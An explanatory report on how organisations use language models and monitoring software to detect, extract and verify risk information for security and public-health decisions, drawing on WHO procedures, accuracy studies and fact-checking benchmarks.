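# Using AI to verify risk information across multiple sources in security and health decisions

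## Risk information and how it is verified

Risk information is any report, reading or message that bears on whether people face harm, such as a news item about a riot, a driver's text about a roadblock or a hospital's count of unexplained fevers. Companies, aid agencies and governments collect it to protect staff, travellers or the public. Some of it is wrong, late or about a different place. Verification means finding out what is true before acting. Organisations now use language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write prose, for parts of this work.

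For example, a security manager might have forty staff in an office near a city's central market. At ten past two, someone posts on a social network that gunmen are attacking the market. Ten minutes later, a local news site reports an explosion and shots in the market district. Then a site that collects headlines from elsewhere reports an attack "this morning" with several dead. The manager has to decide whether to move the staff. Moving them puts them on the street, possibly heading towards the gunmen, but keeping them in the office may leave them in the path of an attack. The three reports could all come from a single source, which would make them weaker evidence than they seem.

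Each of those reports is a signal, meaning a report or pattern that may indicate a danger and that nobody has yet confirmed. An event is something that has happened in the world, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead uses "event" as an administrative status for a signal that has passed verification. Verification means establishing, to the standard a decision needs, whether a reported event is real and its stated details are correct. The details matter as much as the event. Suppose the police later find that the reported attack at the market was a gas cylinder exploding in a restaurant. A manager who had asked only whether something happened at the market would have been correctly told yes, but would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

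Verification is easily confused with detection, summarising and forecasting. Detection means noticing that a report exists. Summarising condenses several reports, and a summary can be faithful to reports that are false. Forecasting estimates what will happen next, for instance whether violence will reach the office street by evening, so there is nothing yet to check it against. A single product may do all four tasks, but doing one well is poor evidence that it does another well.

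### The analyst's steps

The analyst first collects whatever mentions the place, including posts, news items, official notices and messages from colleagues. Then she extracts who, what, where and when from each item. Discrepancies in the market story first appear at this step. The post mentions gunmen, while the news story mentions an explosion and shots but no attackers. The third item mentions deaths and gives a time of day that does not fit.

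Next she works out which reports describe the same event. The third item may be about another town with a central market, or it may be a recirculated report of an attack last year. If she matches reports wrongly, she will count two incidents as one or mistake one incident for several.

Weighing sources involves two judgements that people tend to confuse. Source reliability is how trustworthy a source has been in general, and information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, whoever sent it. A reliable newspaper can publish an inaccurate story when events are chaotic, and an anonymous account may belong to an eyewitness.

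The manager then looks for corroboration from a source that obtained its information separately. If the news site wrote its story from the post, and the headline site reworded the news story, the manager has a copy chain, which is one claim in three wordings. A phone call to the guard at the office door is better evidence than a fourth article. Ukassova and Gambhir, two analysts at the medical and security assistance company International SOS, advise firms to build a network of contacts on the ground, keep lists of trustworthy news sources and social media accounts, and have a process for checking suspicious information that employees pass on.

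The manager also has a storm warning and an airport strike to deal with, so she ranks the signals by how likely, how bad and how soon. How much evidence she needs depends on the order she is considering. Telling people to stay indoors for half an hour does little harm, so one plausible report may justify it. Moving everyone makes sense when the chance that the attack is real, multiplied by the harm a move would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm a needless move would do. If a needless move does a tenth of the harm that a timely one prevents, the break-even probability is about 9%. Nobody has such numbers on the day, but the ratio explains why the same three reports can be more than enough for one order and far too little for another. Risk managers are used to deciding once they have a certain amount of verifiable information. According to Security Management's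 *Risk Management Faces Dizzying Pace of Threats in 2026*, this is now difficult because data arrives in such volume, and so fast, that it is hard to verify in time.

The last step is revision. At five past three the police announce that the cause was a gas cylinder. The manager lifts the order and corrects the log so that next year's assessment of the district does not include an attack that never happened.

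### The same steps in public health

Health agencies have put these steps into published procedures. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO carries them out every day of the year. Staff scan news, social media, government sites and expert blogs through a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), whose language-processing tools make screening easier. Triage analysts compare a promising item with other reports from the same days and with past trends, and talk to disease specialists. They then discard it, watch it for up to a week or two, or declare it a signal and ask for verification.

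The worked example in that article begins with a media report of unexpected deaths, fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of an unnamed country. The analyst suspects cholera, then finds that cholera does not usually occur there and that the share of patients dying is high for cholera. A mismatch with what is normal for the place usually makes a report less credible, but here it also makes the report more urgent, because the system exists to catch unusual outbreaks. WHO's country office raises the report with the health ministry and receives confirmation the next day. An in-depth risk assessment follows within two or three days.

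The ministry's duty to answer comes from international law. Under Articles 9 and 10 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO must consult the state concerned, and try to obtain verification from it, before acting on an unofficial report. Within 24 hours, the state must reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and provide whatever public health information is available on the event. A state can therefore meet the deadline with an acknowledgement and limited early data, without confirming or refuting the report.

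WHO's overview page for the treaty, *International Health Regulations*, lists an amended text as current since 19 September 2025 and as applying to 182 of the 196 states parties. The amendments did not change the 24-hour clause, but they strengthened the wording on what WHO does if a state refuses its offer to help assess an event. WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it; the earlier wording was "may". WHO also has its own staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, and Hamblion and colleagues note that it can verify signals through them while a government's formal answer is pending.

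National teams follow much the same order with local variations:

- In Afghanistan, according to *Strengthening event-based surveillance (EBS)*, local supervisors have 24 hours to settle five questions about a community report. Triage covers two (is it relevant to early warning, and has someone reported it already?) and verification three (is it true, is the source trustworthy, and does it meet the criteria for an event?).
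- At Germany's Robert Koch Institute, as *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* describes, the duty officer checks a signal against official sources and then defends the assessment at a daily round table with the other officers and the team lead.
- South Korea's disease control agency has eight trained people on daily detection, and *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* lists press releases, official statements, embassy letters and the national contact points under the Regulations among the sources they check against.
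- Sri Lanka is at an earlier stage. Eighteen people trained on EIOS there in January 2026, and WHO Sri Lanka's *Pandemic Fund* (2026) still has written procedures for triage and verification among the next steps.

The Afghan question about duplicates can lead supervisors to discard evidence. Removing repeat reports keeps one outbreak from being counted twice, but a second report from a separate witness also corroborates the first, and a supervisor who simply deletes it loses that corroboration.

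Most of these arrangements rely on an authority's answer for verification. WHO even treats a notification from a government's own contact point as an event from the start, with no signal stage. But nobody has a legal duty to reply to the security manager, and the police may not know what happened for hours, so she depends much more on working out which reports are independent of one another. Software would be most useful to her for this task.

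Very few of the signals that WHO scans lead to a verified event. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), in the week of 15 to 21 June 2026 its teams scanned about 666,000 "raw signals", took 36 forward for categorisation, found 33 of those to be distinct, escalated 23 and verified four new events. The four may have begun as signals in earlier weeks, so four out of 36 is not a success rate. WHO also told the World Health Assembly that its systems analysed over 1.2 million signals in the whole of 2024 and verified 494 threats. Two weeks at the June 2026 pace would exceed that signal total, so the two reports almost certainly count different things as signals.

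### What the software does

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, extract facts from a paragraph, translate, and judge whether two passages agree. Its training stops at some date, so on its own it has no information about later events, but it may still produce a plausible account of them.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a way round this. The software searches a collection, such as a news feed or the firm's incident log, for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, ideally citing each one. The answer can be no better than the collection, and the model can still misread a passage. International SOS's *AI dilemma* similarly argues that the usefulness of such tools in security intelligence depends on the quality and traceability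 of their data.

A search agent is a language model that runs its own searches. It writes a query, reads the results, then opens a page or rewords the query, and repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a limit. Basic retrieval-augmented generation retrieves once from a fixed collection, while an agent can search the open web repeatedly, which brings in newer material but also more pages that repeat the same error.

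Automated feeds and search agents collect reports. Language models extract the people, events, places and times, match reports of the same event, and draft the summary. They can also score signals for ranking and, with retrieval, check claims against documents. Weighing sources and recognising independent confirmation are harder to automate, because the text often omits the facts that matter, such as who told whom and who was there. A person normally makes the decision.

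Three measures recur in tests of these tools.

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of real events that a system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of reports without a real event behind them that a system correctly leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of a system's alerts that are real events.

*Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* traces 1,010 signals over two years in a system that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran among herding communities in Ethiopia. A first filter let 265 signals through, and the team verified 168 of those as events, so the filter's positive predictive value was about 63%. Its sensitivity is unknown because calculating it would require counting the real events among the 745 signals that the filter stopped, and the events that nobody reported. Of the 168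 verified events, 58 became alerts, meaning that they called for a response, and MSF responded to 29.

High specificity can be misleading when real events are rare. On a stream the size of WHO's June week, a filter with 99% specificity would still send analysts more than 6,000 false leads.

### Why organisations want help

Much of the recent evidence of demand comes from International SOS. For its *Risk Outlook 2026*, a research firm surveyed 860 people in 94 countries in September 2025, all responsible for the health and security of staff, students or others. They rated the ability to verify risk information quickly as the most critical factor in responding to new risks, and 20% believed they had this ability. Some 74% said the time for critical decisions was getting shorter. Only 6% ranked AI as important in helping them manage risk.

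By mid-2026 the company had run another survey, this time of 257 senior risk, security and health professionals in 53 countries. Nearly 60% of them saw the greatest potential for AI in verifying or validating information across multiple sources, according to Health & Protection's *AI adds benefits and drawbacks when verifying risk information*. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 6%, because the earlier question was about what helps now rather than where AI has the most potential, and the samples differ.

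Sims, in *International SOS highlights AI’s double-edged role in security management*, reports that 42% of respondents to the second survey said either that false, misleading or unverified information had affected their organisation or that they lacked the visibility to determine its impact. The figure combines people who know their organisation was affected with people who cannot tell. If the second group is larger, the finding is mostly about poor visibility, and the 42% cannot be used as a rate of harm.

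Both surveys collected opinions, and neither tested a tool. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its global security director, Cvete Koneska, may well be right to recommend "a human-led model" for AI in risk management, but the company sells that model. In a press release that ran as Business Standard's *Risk Outlook 2027*, it claims to have nearly 13,000 experts and more than 9,000 client organisations.

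Some of the mid-2026 answers concern slow or unclear responses to new risks, which no verification tool would fix. Only 10% of respondents said their organisation could respond "very quickly" to new risks, while 68% chose "fairly quickly" and 20% said it was not quick at all. Sims also reports that 17% were unclear about what happens next when a new risk emerges and 25% about what triggers escalation. Only around 20% were very clear on how global and local responses fit together. A manager who knows what happened at the market by half past two still needs to know whether she may close the office herself or has to wake someone at headquarters first.

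## Finding and reading reports of possible incidents

Incident-monitoring software processes each article or post in much the same order. It drops off-topic items, translates text where needed, extracts the place, date, cause and any numbers, and groups reports of the same event. The analyst then sees a structured signal, such as the row "explosion, central market, 14:10, casualties unknown" with links to three reports. A mistake at an early step carries through to that row, which has the same format as a correct one.

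Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues describe a system for monitoring bird flu through news articles in *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*. They searched Google News in local languages, using terms such as "Vogelgrippe" for Germany, and took older articles from the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT), a machine-built index of world news. In total they collected 85,381 articles covering 28 European countries from January 2021 to January 2026. To read the articles, they ran Qwen 2.5 14B on their own computers. This is an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In early trials, smaller models had made up details more often when reading veterinary news in several languages. They told the model to ignore stories about cooking, sport and politics, reject events outside Europe, work out relative dates from the day of publication,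 and answer in fixed fields.

### Relevance and language

The model kept 43,416 articles, about half. One expert annotated 400 articles by hand to check the results. About 80% of the articles that the model classified as relevant were relevant, and it found 90% of the relevant ones. The 10% it missed are the more worrying error because analysts never see those articles, whereas they can dismiss an irrelevant one in seconds.

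An article can also be on the right topic without reporting an incident. The researchers print a sample of the model's output for a French article about the town of Grimaud. According to the model's summary, bird flu had affected the supply of animal feed and raised costs for a local animal charity. The model filed this as a warning about wild birds, with an event date of 1 January 2023, though nothing in the summary suggests that any bird in Grimaud was ill.

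One way to separate incident reports from general discussion is to require specific details as well as a matching topic. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for news about incidents involving AI systems, and its method would work for other subjects. A language model counted an article as discussion unless it found an actor, a type of incident, the AI system involved, and either a time or a place. In a test on 2,000 articles that people had labelled, 90% of the articles classed as incident reports were correct, but the method found only 76% of the incident reports in the sample. Missing the rest may be acceptable for a research dataset, but it could be a problem for a security manager, because the first post about an attack often lacks these details.

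Language problems begin when a system collects articles, and later steps can't recover the ones it missed. According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GDELT leans heavily towards English and indexes too little local-language reporting on conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

Current language models can read many languages without a separate translation step, but their answers still need to use the same terms for the same things. In the bird-flu test, the model at first seemed to find only 40% of the species that the articles mentioned. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers added French and German words such as "canards" (ducks) to the scoring dictionary, so part of the apparent failure came from the scoring. A live system has the same problem, since an analyst who filters for "ducks" will miss a row containing "canards".

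### Place, date, cause and counts

Researchers usually score extraction with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 (it is their harmonic mean, so one bad score pulls it down sharply). Here precision and recall refer to single values, such as a date or a place, and not to whole events. Across six fields, Paudyal and colleagues report an average F1, or macro-F1, of 0.75. The average hides large differences between fields:

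| Field | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Country | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Type of signal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| City and region | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Date of event | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Species | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The model usually got the country right, and the date to within a day, but it found only about half of the cities and regions. The city or region matters most to someone with an office in one district. Place names are also ambiguous. A report of shooting in "Tripoli" may concern Libya or Lebanon, and a short post may not make clear which. When the researchers linked articles to official outbreak records, they checked whether one place name contained the other, which cannot distinguish two towns with the same name.

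Language models have a clearer advantage over older software in extracting counts. *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models for Event Detection and Extraction* (Tanev, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with two rule-based systems that run on the European Commission's news-monitoring platform. A rule-based system looks for patterns people wrote in advance, such as a number followed by "people died". The team, mostly from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, annotated the titles and opening lines of 854 health articles from 2024, sentence by sentence. On the number of people infected or hurt, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.84, against 0.61 for the rules. On deaths the gap was much smaller, 0.97 against 0.92. The death scores probably overstate the accuracy of both, because an empty answer counted as zero and many opening sentences mention no deaths.

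In the same test, the models consistently gave wrong two-letter codes for a handful of countries, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they often wrote "DCG" instead of the standard "CD". The researchers corrected the codes before scoring. Without that correction, a database could file an Ebola report under a nonexistent country, and an analyst who filtered for Congo would not find it.

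The language models lost their advantage on a simpler question, whether an article reported a health event at all. Every system, including the rules, had precision of about 40% and recall between 93% and 100%. The researchers suspect that the causes were a weak pre-filter and a prompt that did not ask specifically for health events. A filter that let every article through would have perfect recall, so these results are poor evidence that any of the systems did this task well.

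A model may also fill in a detail that the report does not contain. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, worked with the staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who record attacks from news reports. If no report gives a casualty figure, the correct entry is "not available". Most of the models they tested recognised only about a quarter of such gaps and supplied a value for the rest. Larger models did not do significantly better overall. An analyst who sees an invented "three dead" has no reason to phone someone for the figure, as she would if the entry were blank. Instructions alone may not prevent this. Tanev and colleagues told the model seven times in their prompt not to invent things, but their scores do not separately measure how often it followed that instruction.

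Flawed extraction can still save time if an expert checks it. In the terrorism test, experts who could see the model's suggestions finished 25% faster. They accepted its suggested country 92% of the time but its suggested location only 40% of the time, which fits the weakness the bird-flu study found.

### Coding conflict and protest

Security teams need to know what kind of incident a report describes, because a battle between armed groups, an attack on civilians and a protest each call for different precautions. The usual benchmark for classifying incidents is the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), whose staff record political violence and protests around the world using fixed definitions.

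In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked models to sort 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, including battles, riots, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models agreed with ACLED on 65% to 79% of the Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian ones. Two models that the researchers had further trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94% to 97%. One of these, a version of Llama, rose from 69% to 96% on the Cameroonian events after the extra training. Much of the original disagreement probably came from the models' unfamiliarity with ACLED's definitions, which a model can learn from examples.

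These accuracies overstate how well the models would handle a live feed. The models read ACLED's own notes on each event, short descriptions written by a trained person who had already sorted through the reports, whereas a security manager has the unsorted reports. The general-purpose models were also small, with three to seven billion parameters, chosen because they are cheap and quick to run. A buyer therefore cannot use the test to judge how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

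The direction of the mistakes also matters. Gemma, one of the small models, labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite error. Inserting phrases that made an actor sound illegitimate changed up to 67% of a general-purpose model's answers for Cameroon and 34% for Nigeria. This is a serious weakness in a security feed, where the first account of a clash often comes from one of the sides. The specially trained models hardly reacted to such phrases, but they still treated actors unequally. In Nigeria, they gave state forces the more legitimate label 36.5% more often than non-state groups in the same tactical situation.

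Agreement with ACLED is also an imperfect test of accuracy, because a model could match ACLED perfectly and still miss the attacks missing from its records. ACLED's staff rely on news, aid organisations and government sources, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* notes that ACLED systematically under-records events in countries where the media have less access.

### Matching reports of one event

Once the fields are in place, the system has to decide which rows describe the same event. Gu and colleagues tested this on 500 documents from February 2022, which they chose because the start of the war in Ukraine had produced many new events. Experts sorted the documents into 371 sets, one for each event. The database's existing software, which compares documents by the words they share, reproduced 12 of those sets exactly.

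GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compared documents two at a time and got 105 of the experts' sets exactly right. Its main difficulty was news digests. A digest that covers a bombing in one city and a shooting in another can match articles about both, which merges the two events into one. When the researchers had the model first split digests into single-event passages, it got 203 sets exactly right, and F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.63. This was the best result of any method, but 168 sets were still wrong in some way.

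Another method turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups documents whose numbers are close. Its precision was 0.89 and its recall only 0.51, so the reports it grouped usually belonged together, but it missed about half of the matches. It also takes much less computation than carefully comparing every possible pair, which requires about 125,000 comparisons for 500 documents and about 50 million for 10,000. Large systems therefore use this method to shortlist likely matches and carefully compare only those.

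If software puts reports A and C in the same group because both match B, a single wrong match can merge two whole groups. When Zhang and colleagues grouped reports this way in a preliminary version of *RiskNet*, one "incident" contained more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a stricter rule, under which a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there. On a test set with 351 real incidents, the strict rule produced 476 groups. About half of the individual matches were still wrong, so the grouping depended heavily on the strict rule.

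The strict rule reduces one kind of error but increases another. If software merges two bombings on the same afternoon, the second site disappears from the map and the casualty figures get mixed up. The manager may think a wave of attacks has begun if the software splits one bombing into three. Splitting is usually easier to fix, since an analyst can see three similar rows side by side, while a merged event shows no sign that anything is missing. Even correct grouping shows only that the reports concern one event, because they may all copy the same original.

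### What a first filter can and cannot do

A filter can be useful even if most of the cases it flags are false alarms. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, had GPT-4o-mini search the notes of 5,299 surgical cases from 2023 for signs of infection at the surgical site. Hospital staff had already identified 146 infections. The model flagged all 146 (100% sensitivity), along with 1,576 cases without an infection (69.4% specificity), so about 8.5% of the flagged cases were infections (the positive predictive value).

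With this tool, staff would read 1,722 records instead of 5,299. The researchers put the reduction at 66%, though their counts give 67.5%. The saving depends almost entirely on trusting the model when it finds no infection, and the infection specialists who tried it said it made them more confident that "a no is really a no". The model missed none of the 146 infections, but its true miss rate could still be around 2%. The researchers also had no way to credit the model for finding an infection that staff had overlooked. The saving at this hospital would be smaller because it has other software that also narrows down the records.

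Staff could not tell from the model's flags which of the 1,722 flagged patients were infected. In a sample of 50 false alarms, the model had misclassified harmless fluid as infection, reacted to words such as "discharge" even when the notes described it as bloody or serous, and flagged patients who were having surgery to treat an infection they already had. A similar confusion of old and new can occur in security news, where coverage of a trial or an anniversary can make last year's attack look like a new one. The tool also read only the notes, while specialists use laboratory results as well to confirm an infection.

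False alarms become a much bigger problem when real incidents are rare. Suppose 10,000 reports come in and 20 of them describe real incidents. A filter with 90% sensitivity catches 18. If its specificity is 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. The analyst receives about 218 alerts, of which about 8% are real.

This is almost the same share as in the surgical study, even though the imaginary filter has far higher specificity. The shares are similar because infections were about fourteen times as common among the patients as real incidents are in the stream. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's specificity figure unless she knows how rare the events are in her own feed.

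In this example, improving specificity would help more than improving sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add two real incidents and raise the share of real alerts only to 9%. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.8% would cut the false alerts from 200 to 20, and nearly half of the alerts would then be real. However, a stricter threshold for raising an alert usually lowers sensitivity. Adding a second filter as good as the first would leave about 16 real alerts and 4 false ones if the two filters made unrelated mistakes, but a convincing false report is likely to get past both.

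The filter is still useful because the analyst reads 218 reports instead of 10,000. However, two real incidents are among the 9,782 reports that nobody will read.

Measured systems show the same pattern, though results vary widely. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled results from a review of 34 studies. Specificity was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.99), sensitivity 0.64 (0.37 to 0.85) and positive predictive value 0.36 (0.14 to 0.66). In individual studies, positive predictive value ranged from 0.06, for a system in which communities in Sierra Leone were asked to report possible Ebola, to 0.95, for a text-message reporting system in Yemen.

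The three pooled figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't describe a typical system. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well systems sorted individual records into groups of symptoms, while the predictive value applies to alerts. A separate analysis found that systems detected 91% of outbreaks. This is compatible with a sensitivity of 64%, because an outbreak produces many records and a system can miss a third of them and still detect the outbreak. A single attack may produce only one early post, so security teams should not rely on other records to make up for a missed one.

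The review is also a poor guide to language models. The studies date from 2002 to 2022, and most concern systems that track emergency visits, telephone calls to nurses, ambulance dispatches and similar data. One author carried out the review, and results differed so much between studies that the pooled values are rough at best. The arithmetic of rare events still applies to language models, as it does to any filter.

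### EIOS 2.0 and the people who use it

WHO's main tool for this work, the EIOS system, moved to version 2.0 at the end of September 2025. WHO developed it with the Joint Research Centre and the company Adappt.ai. The November newsletter (EIOS, 2025) describes the additions in general terms as artificial intelligence, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface, and gives no accuracy figures.

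The software gathers articles from many sources and lets users filter them by category, country or province. Analysts set up boards for the topics they follow, and pin or flag articles that deserve attention. In Ghana, the system has more than 50 users from the health and veterinary services, the environment and disaster agencies, the food and drugs authority and WHO's country office. They scan the media with it but verify the reports themselves.

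WHO's regional office for Africa has built a browser extension that automatically separates possible alerts from irrelevant articles and highlights the alerts inside EIOS, according to the September newsletter (EIOS, 2025). Highlighting the alerts is safer than deleting the other articles, because analysts can still find alerts that the classifier missed. They are less likely to do so if they get used to reading only the highlighted articles.

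The same newsletter gives results from South Korea's disease control agency, which used the earlier version of EIOS between June and October 2023. Its staff screened nearly 100,000 articles and detected 425 events. They found eight of these through EIOS an average of 20 days before an official posting. That is a real gain for those eight, but they make up less than 2% of the total, so it would be wrong to expect the same lead for a typical event.

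The bird-flu study reports a lead of similar size. Paudyal and colleagues found that media signals preceded official notification by a median of 13 days in France and 14 days in Germany. They counted only the events for which the media date came first, 365 in France and 908 in Germany, so cases in which officials were quicker could not lower the median. They also measured from the event date given in the article, not the article's publication date. If a newspaper reported dead birds ten days after they died, those ten days counted as part of the lead. The figure therefore mostly measures how long official notification takes, and an analyst's actual warning would have been shorter by the time newspapers took to report the event.

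A simple count of articles predicted the following week's outbreaks in small German districts as well as a model that also used the details Qwen had extracted. Those details still help a person who wants to know what happened and where, but they do not show whether the articles are true. The expert who scored Qwen compared its output with the text of each article, so a false rumour extracted accurately would have counted as correct.

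The same would happen with the reported market attack. A flawless system would record the first post as "armed attack, central market, 14:10", group it with the two articles that followed and put it at the top of the manager's screen. Every field would match the post but the record would still be wrong, because the cause was a gas cylinder. Good detection shows her the claim quickly, but she needs evidence from outside the post to verify it.

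## Checking a claim against retrieved evidence

Claim verification compares a statement from a report with documents from elsewhere to decide what they establish about it. Most datasets use some version of four verdicts, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, define roughly as follows:

- **Supported**: the evidence directly confirms the core of the claim.
- **Refuted**: the best available evidence directly contradicts the core of the claim.
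- **Not enough evidence**: the evidence does not justify any other verdict. The claim may still be true.
- **Conflicting evidence**: credible sources disagree about the core of the claim, and nothing available settles which is right.

A system that answers "not enough evidence" abstains. If evidence is missing, the manager should look for more or phone someone, but if credible sources conflict, she needs to find out which one is wrong or out of date.

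### From a report to a verdict

Suppose that at ten to three the manager receives the message "The airport is closed after an explosion". Two colleagues are due to fly at five.

A checking system first splits the message into at least three claims: the airport is closed, there has been an explosion, and the explosion caused the closure. The message does not give the explosion's location, though most readers will assume it was the airport. If the system adds "at the airport" while splitting the message, it changes the claim before checking it.

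The system then searches for evidence about the claim. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Embedding search compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can match "all departures suspended" with "closed". Hybrid search merges the two rankings. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes twentieth in both lists therefore beats one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other.

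The search returns up to 40 passages, too many to read closely, so a small ranking model compares each one with the claim and the system keeps at most eight. For the airport, suppose it keeps four:

- The airport's own page, updated at 14:40, announces that all departures are suspended and gives no reason.
- A union statement from the day before announces a strike by ground staff from two o'clock.
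- A news item about the market mentions an explosion there and, in its last line, the closed airport.
- An old article describes an explosion at the same airport three years ago.

A language model then marks each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and gives a verdict. The passages support the part of the claim about the closure. The news item also reports an explosion, but in the city centre. No passage connects the explosion with the closure, and the strike is another possible cause, so the right verdict on the cause is "not enough evidence". A careless reader can easily assume that the explosion caused the closure, because the news item mentions both.

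Finally, ordinary program code validates the model's answer. Pavlíček and colleagues used four rules. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. "Supported" also requires the model to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim, which should stop it from approving the whole airport message based on the closure alone. The verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if passages point both ways, and only then. When a claim contains a phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said it and when. An answer that fails a rule becomes "not enough evidence".

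The manager can now cancel the car to the airport, since the closure alone justifies that. If her colleagues were already in the terminal, the cause would matter much more, because they might have to leave the building. A system that gives one verdict for the whole message is less useful to her, because "supported" would be wrong about the cause and "not enough evidence" would hide the closure.

### The benchmarks

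Researchers test these systems on collections of claims with known verdicts. The claims in one such collection, FEVER, are based on Wikipedia, and each claim that Wikipedia can support or refute comes with the sentences that do so. FEVER has no verdict for conflicting evidence. FEVER 2.0, a later version, adds claims that people wrote to cause systems to make errors.

AVeriTeC is closer to the manager's problem. It contains 4,568 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with questions and answers drawn from web pages as evidence. It uses all four verdicts, though very unevenly. In the training portion, 57% of the claims are refuted, 9% lack enough evidence and 6% have conflicting evidence. In the sample of 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time.

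Two competitions have also used AVeriTeC. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that 21 teams entered the first and that the winner scored 63%. The 2025 competition allowed only open models, which anyone can download and run, and gave each system less than a minute per claim. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a correct verdict counted only if the evidence behind it also passed a quality threshold. Scores from this competition are therefore stricter than plain accuracy, and they don't measure what the strongest commercial models can do.

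### Errors with the evidence in hand

A system can give a wrong verdict because it didn't find the evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it found. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Pavlíček and colleagues recorded which passages reached the model, what verdict it gave and what the validation rules did to that verdict. They tested 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC on Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

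Searching was almost trivial in the first test because the collections held only passages that the benchmarks' annotators had picked out, 46 for all the FEVER claims combined. A single hybrid search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Sixteen of these were Wikipedia claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence". In 56 of the other 62 errors, the model had been given all the evidence.

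One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that contradicts this. The model marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, the validation rules changed it to "not enough evidence", which was also wrong.

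The most common error of this kind was abstaining on a claim that the evidence settled. There were 33 such errors with complete evidence, and in 15 of them the model itself abstained, often because it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not accept a passage calling a film science fiction as evidence that the film was not horror. In other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model answered that the passages did not address the event itself. The explanations are tentative because the researchers used another language model, Claude, to sort these cases by cause, and no human independently checked the results. The counts come directly from the saved answers.

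In the other 18, the model gave a supported or refuted verdict and the validation rules cancelled it. On AVeriTeC, validation reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. The rule about reported speech caused most of the harm. It withheld ten verdicts across the three datasets, seven of which had been correct. It ran on a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb of speaking. Early security reports are full of "police said" and "according to witnesses", so this rule would run on a large part of the manager's feed.

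This is a reason to test validation rules rather than drop them, because a manager can't use a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage. The rules also caught real contradictions, as in the Labor Day case. They went wrong by forcing an abstention when the answer already contained enough information to repair it. This happened in five of the 33 cases, and in all five, taking the verdict from the model's own marks on the passages would have given the right result.

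Other models make these errors too. The researchers gave identical passages to ten open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained on the fewest claims, 17, which was fewer than the 27- and 122-billion-parameter models from the same family. The worst model abstained on 82. But the researchers did not check whether these passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

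### Errors in finding the evidence

The second test used the same claims and model with realistic collections: about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. With a single hybrid search, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The places where errors arose changed too. This table covers the claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence:

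| What happened | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but dropped some when selecting passages | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The model had complete evidence and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

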